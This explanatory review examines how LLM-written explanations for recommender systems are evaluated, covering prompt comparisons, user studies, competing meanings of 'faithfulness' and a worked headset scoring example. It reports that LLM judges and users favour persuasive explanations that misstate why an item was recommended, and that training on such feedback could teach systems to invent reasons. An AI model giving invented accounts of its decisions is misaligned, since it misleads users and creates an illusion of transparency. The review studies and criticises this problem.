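An LLM judge's agreement with people is weak evidence that it can judge truthfulness, because a judge that copied these participants perfectly would also prefer the invented explanations. A system that trains on simulated user feedback, as HF4Rec does, could then learn to write invented explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using LLM judges to narrow a long list of formats before testing with people, and checking the facts separately.

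### What different prompts gain and lose

In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (May 2026), Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared four prompts with a fixed template. They used music data from Last.fm, film data from MovieLens, and three kinds of recommender: one based on similar users, one based on matrix factorisation, and one that gave everyone the most popular items.

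The minimal prompt contained the item and one sentence about the recommendation method. The context-rich prompt added the user's profile, favourites and recent activity. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same information and an instruction to analyse the user's preferences before writing. The persona prompt included an instruction to write as a critic would in a personalised newsletter.

For each dataset, the researchers took 50 users and five recommendations per recommender, which gave 7,500 explanations in all, including the templates. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations and also judged them, and no people took part. The average scores for music, out of 5, were:

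| | Persuasiveness | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 2.77 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Minimal | 3.25 | 3.16 | 4.12 |
| Context-rich | 4.32 | 3.72 | 4.57 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.28 | 3.88 | 4.81 |
| Persona | 4.62 | 3.65 | 4.63 |

The critic's voice raised persuasiveness by 0.30 and lowered transparency by 0.07 compared with the context-rich prompt. For films, persuasiveness rose by 0.27 and transparency fell by 0.12. The prompts ranked similarly when Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 wrote the explanations, though GPT-4.1-mini was still the only judge.

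The judge's transparency scores did not track faithfulness for the popularity recommender. The template explanation said that the item was popular, which was the true and only reason for the recommendation. The judge gave it 1.01 for transparency on the music data, almost the lowest possible score. Explanations that drew on the user's tastes scored between 3.40 and 3.71, although those tastes had not influenced the recommendation. Their overall averages (4.05 to 4.18) were close to those for the personalised recommenders (4.25 to 4.51).

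Oshchepkov and Tommasel conclude that the user information in the prompt matters more to perceived quality than the recommender's internal structure. They suggest that designers could therefore treat recommending and explaining as separate problems, but they also warn that the generated explanations may persuade people without reflecting how the system works. The warning seems better supported than the suggestion, because designers can't use a transparency score that gives lower marks to explanations that state the true reason to check whether the separation has done any harm.

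The study also measured satisfaction, but the judge scored it almost the same as persuasiveness. For music, the two averages were identical to two decimal places in 14 of the 15 combinations of recommender and explanation type. An overall average therefore counts persuasiveness twice, which can change which prompt ranks higher. For the similar-users recommender, the persona prompt scores 4.45 and chain-of-thought 4.36 with satisfaction included, but 4.35 and 4.37 without it.

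### Explanations of people's own recommendations

In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) asked people in the US about films recommended to them personally. Participants marked which of a set of popular films they had seen, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended others. One group received no explanation, another received a generic explanation about the film alone, and a third received one that connected the film with their viewing history.

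Of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, 759 passed the checks for attention, speed and honesty. They gave 2,740 sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| | No explanation | Generic | With viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Practical help in deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
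| Intention to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Explanations with the viewing history scored significantly higher than no explanation on all four measures. Generic explanations did no better than no explanation on three of the measures, and they reduced the fourth, people's intention to watch.

That last result is less certain because most participants rated several films. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the drop of 0.23 was no longer significant. The viewing-history explanations still raised the first measure by 0.42 and intention by 0.28, but their effects on the other two measures were no longer significant.

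Mentioning more of the films a person had seen raised the scores slightly, but some of the 30 people interviewed afterwards complained of too much detail. The system knew which films participants had watched, but not whether they had liked them. Feng and colleagues point out that such explanations can assume preferences people don't have, which may eventually reduce their trust in the system.

People who intend to watch a film may not watch it, and nobody checked whether participants enjoyed the films. In the Belgian experiment with 326 participants, explanations had no detectable effect on how much people liked the recommended films.

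### "Faithfulness" on a rating form

Some rating schemes ask about faithfulness directly. For *HELM*, 12 experts in film, books and food rated recommendations in 847 scenarios. The form asked whether each explanation accurately reflected the rationale for the recommendation. A program separately calculated the share of an explanation's claims that matched the item's data:

| System | Expert rating out of 5 | Claims that match item data |
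|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.02 | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.58 | 76.2% |
| P5, a model trained for recommendation | 3.45 | 84.3% |
| Collaborative filter with templates | 3.78 | 97.1% |

The experts rated GPT-4 as the most faithful, although its explanations matched the data less often than those from P5 or the templates. The program's score measures only factual consistency. Under the published formula, claims that the program can't check also lower the score, so the 18.3% missing from GPT-4's score may not all be errors.

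Other researchers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Sani and colleagues apply it to whether an explanation's tone fits the predicted rating. Wang and colleagues measure "user-side faithfulness", an explanation's agreement with the reasons consumers reported, and separately test whether the explanation names the places that drove the recommendation. Two published faithfulness scores may therefore measure entirely different things.

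A better form or more careful experts would not solve the problem, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the recommender works. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, give the example of a system that recommends *The Bourne Identity* with the explanation that it is an action film about a spy, like the James Bond films the user prefers. This explanation could be faithful if the recommender compares the films' contents. If it uses collaborative filtering, the explanation is misleading, because the real reason is that people who liked the Bond films also liked this one.

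Someone who sees only the sentence, the film and the user can't tell the two cases apart. Raters can still identify the claims about the decision in a text, and the auditor can then compare those claims with the results of intervention tests.

### Does a useful justification have to describe the algorithm?

Maes and colleagues call an explanation misleading if it is both inaccurate and persuasive. They count it as inaccurate if it gets facts wrong or misrepresents how the system works. They argue that such explanations lead people to accept items under false pretences and create an illusion of transparency. This gives platforms, which already know far more than their users, even more power over them. A deceptive explanation might increase sales for a while but could later damage the platform's credibility.

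The opposing view is that users mostly want to know whether an item is good. In *Generating Post-Hoc Review-based Natural Language Justifications for Recommender Systems*, Musto, de Gemmis and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system works, from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good. To help people make a more informed choice, their system writes justifications from reviews of the recommended item and uses no information about the recommender.

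There is some evidence that users accept explanations that don't show how the recommender works. In *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira let a complex model choose films and then ran six simple recommenders on its choices. If a simple recommender also gave a film a high score, its reason could serve as the explanation, for example that the film shares a feature with others the user likes. Participants accepted these explanations and preferred short, simple ones to full disclosure of the mechanism. They rated explanations based on popularity lowest. Shmaryahu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations aren't transparent, but argue that they can still help people decide.

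However, users' acceptance of the explanations can't settle the dispute, because that acceptance is what worries the critics. Musto and colleagues report that their justifications made the recommendation process more transparent to users, although the system that wrote them had no information about that process. This looks very much like the illusion of transparency that Maes and colleagues describe. The justifications also draw only on points that reviewers liked, so they leave out every complaint and are a doubtful basis for an informed choice.

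The two views require a shop to tell its customers different things. Under the first, if similar shoppers' choices put the headset ahead, the shop has to say so. It may simplify, but it should admit when an explanation is an approximation and shouldn't imply that the whole system works the way one example does. Under the second, the shop has to give accurate and relevant information about the headset's comfort and battery, but it doesn't have to mention similar shoppers.

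Much of the disagreement disappears if a justification is limited to "you might like this headset", with no claim about why the shop chose it. Such a text seems acceptable for most purchases if it includes real drawbacks. Sponsorship is the exception. If an airline has paid for its place at the top of the list, a traveller needs to know that to judge the recommendation, even if the flight is described accurately.

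### A scoring sheet for the headset

Suppose the shop is choosing between two explanations for the headset that led its competitor by 0.20:

- Text A: "We chose this headset over the other one for its soft padding and long battery life. You loved the comfort of your old headphones."
- Text B: "We put this headset first because shoppers with similar tastes chose it more often than the other one."

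Intervention tests show that the headset would lose without the similar-user scores and would lead by 0.25 without the attribute scores. The shop also asks shoppers to rate the texts and to choose between the two headsets. Without any explanation, 60% choose the one that suits them better. With invented ratings, the sheet might look like this:

| Part | Check | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
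| Factual consistency | Statements about products and shoppers that the records support | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Faithfulness | Cited grounds that helped the headset win | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Faithfulness | Decisive grounds left out | Similar shoppers | None |
| Usefulness | Helps me decide, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Usefulness | Shoppers who choose the more suitable headset | 61% | 60% |

Text A is not faithful. It is more popular than text B, but it hardly helps anyone choose better. Persuasiveness isn't rated because a text can persuade someone to choose the wrong headset.

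Now suppose the shop converts the first two parts to a five-point scale and averages them with four ratings from shoppers:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Transparency, as rated | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Understanding, as rated | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Satisfaction | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Helps me decide | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 4.03 | 3.97 |

Text A scores higher, although it gives a false account of the decision. The ratings for transparency and understanding, the two that sound closest to faithfulness, help to hide this failure.

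HELM combines its scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a high score can't fully make up for a low one. This would give text A 3.59 and text B 3.90. The order is now right, but text A would still pass if the shop required 3.5.

A safer rule is to set a separate pass mark for each part and compare usefulness only among texts that pass the other two. The shop could also rewrite text A as "This headset has soft padding and a long battery life." That version makes no claim about the decision, so its faithfulness entry should be "no claim" instead of a pass.
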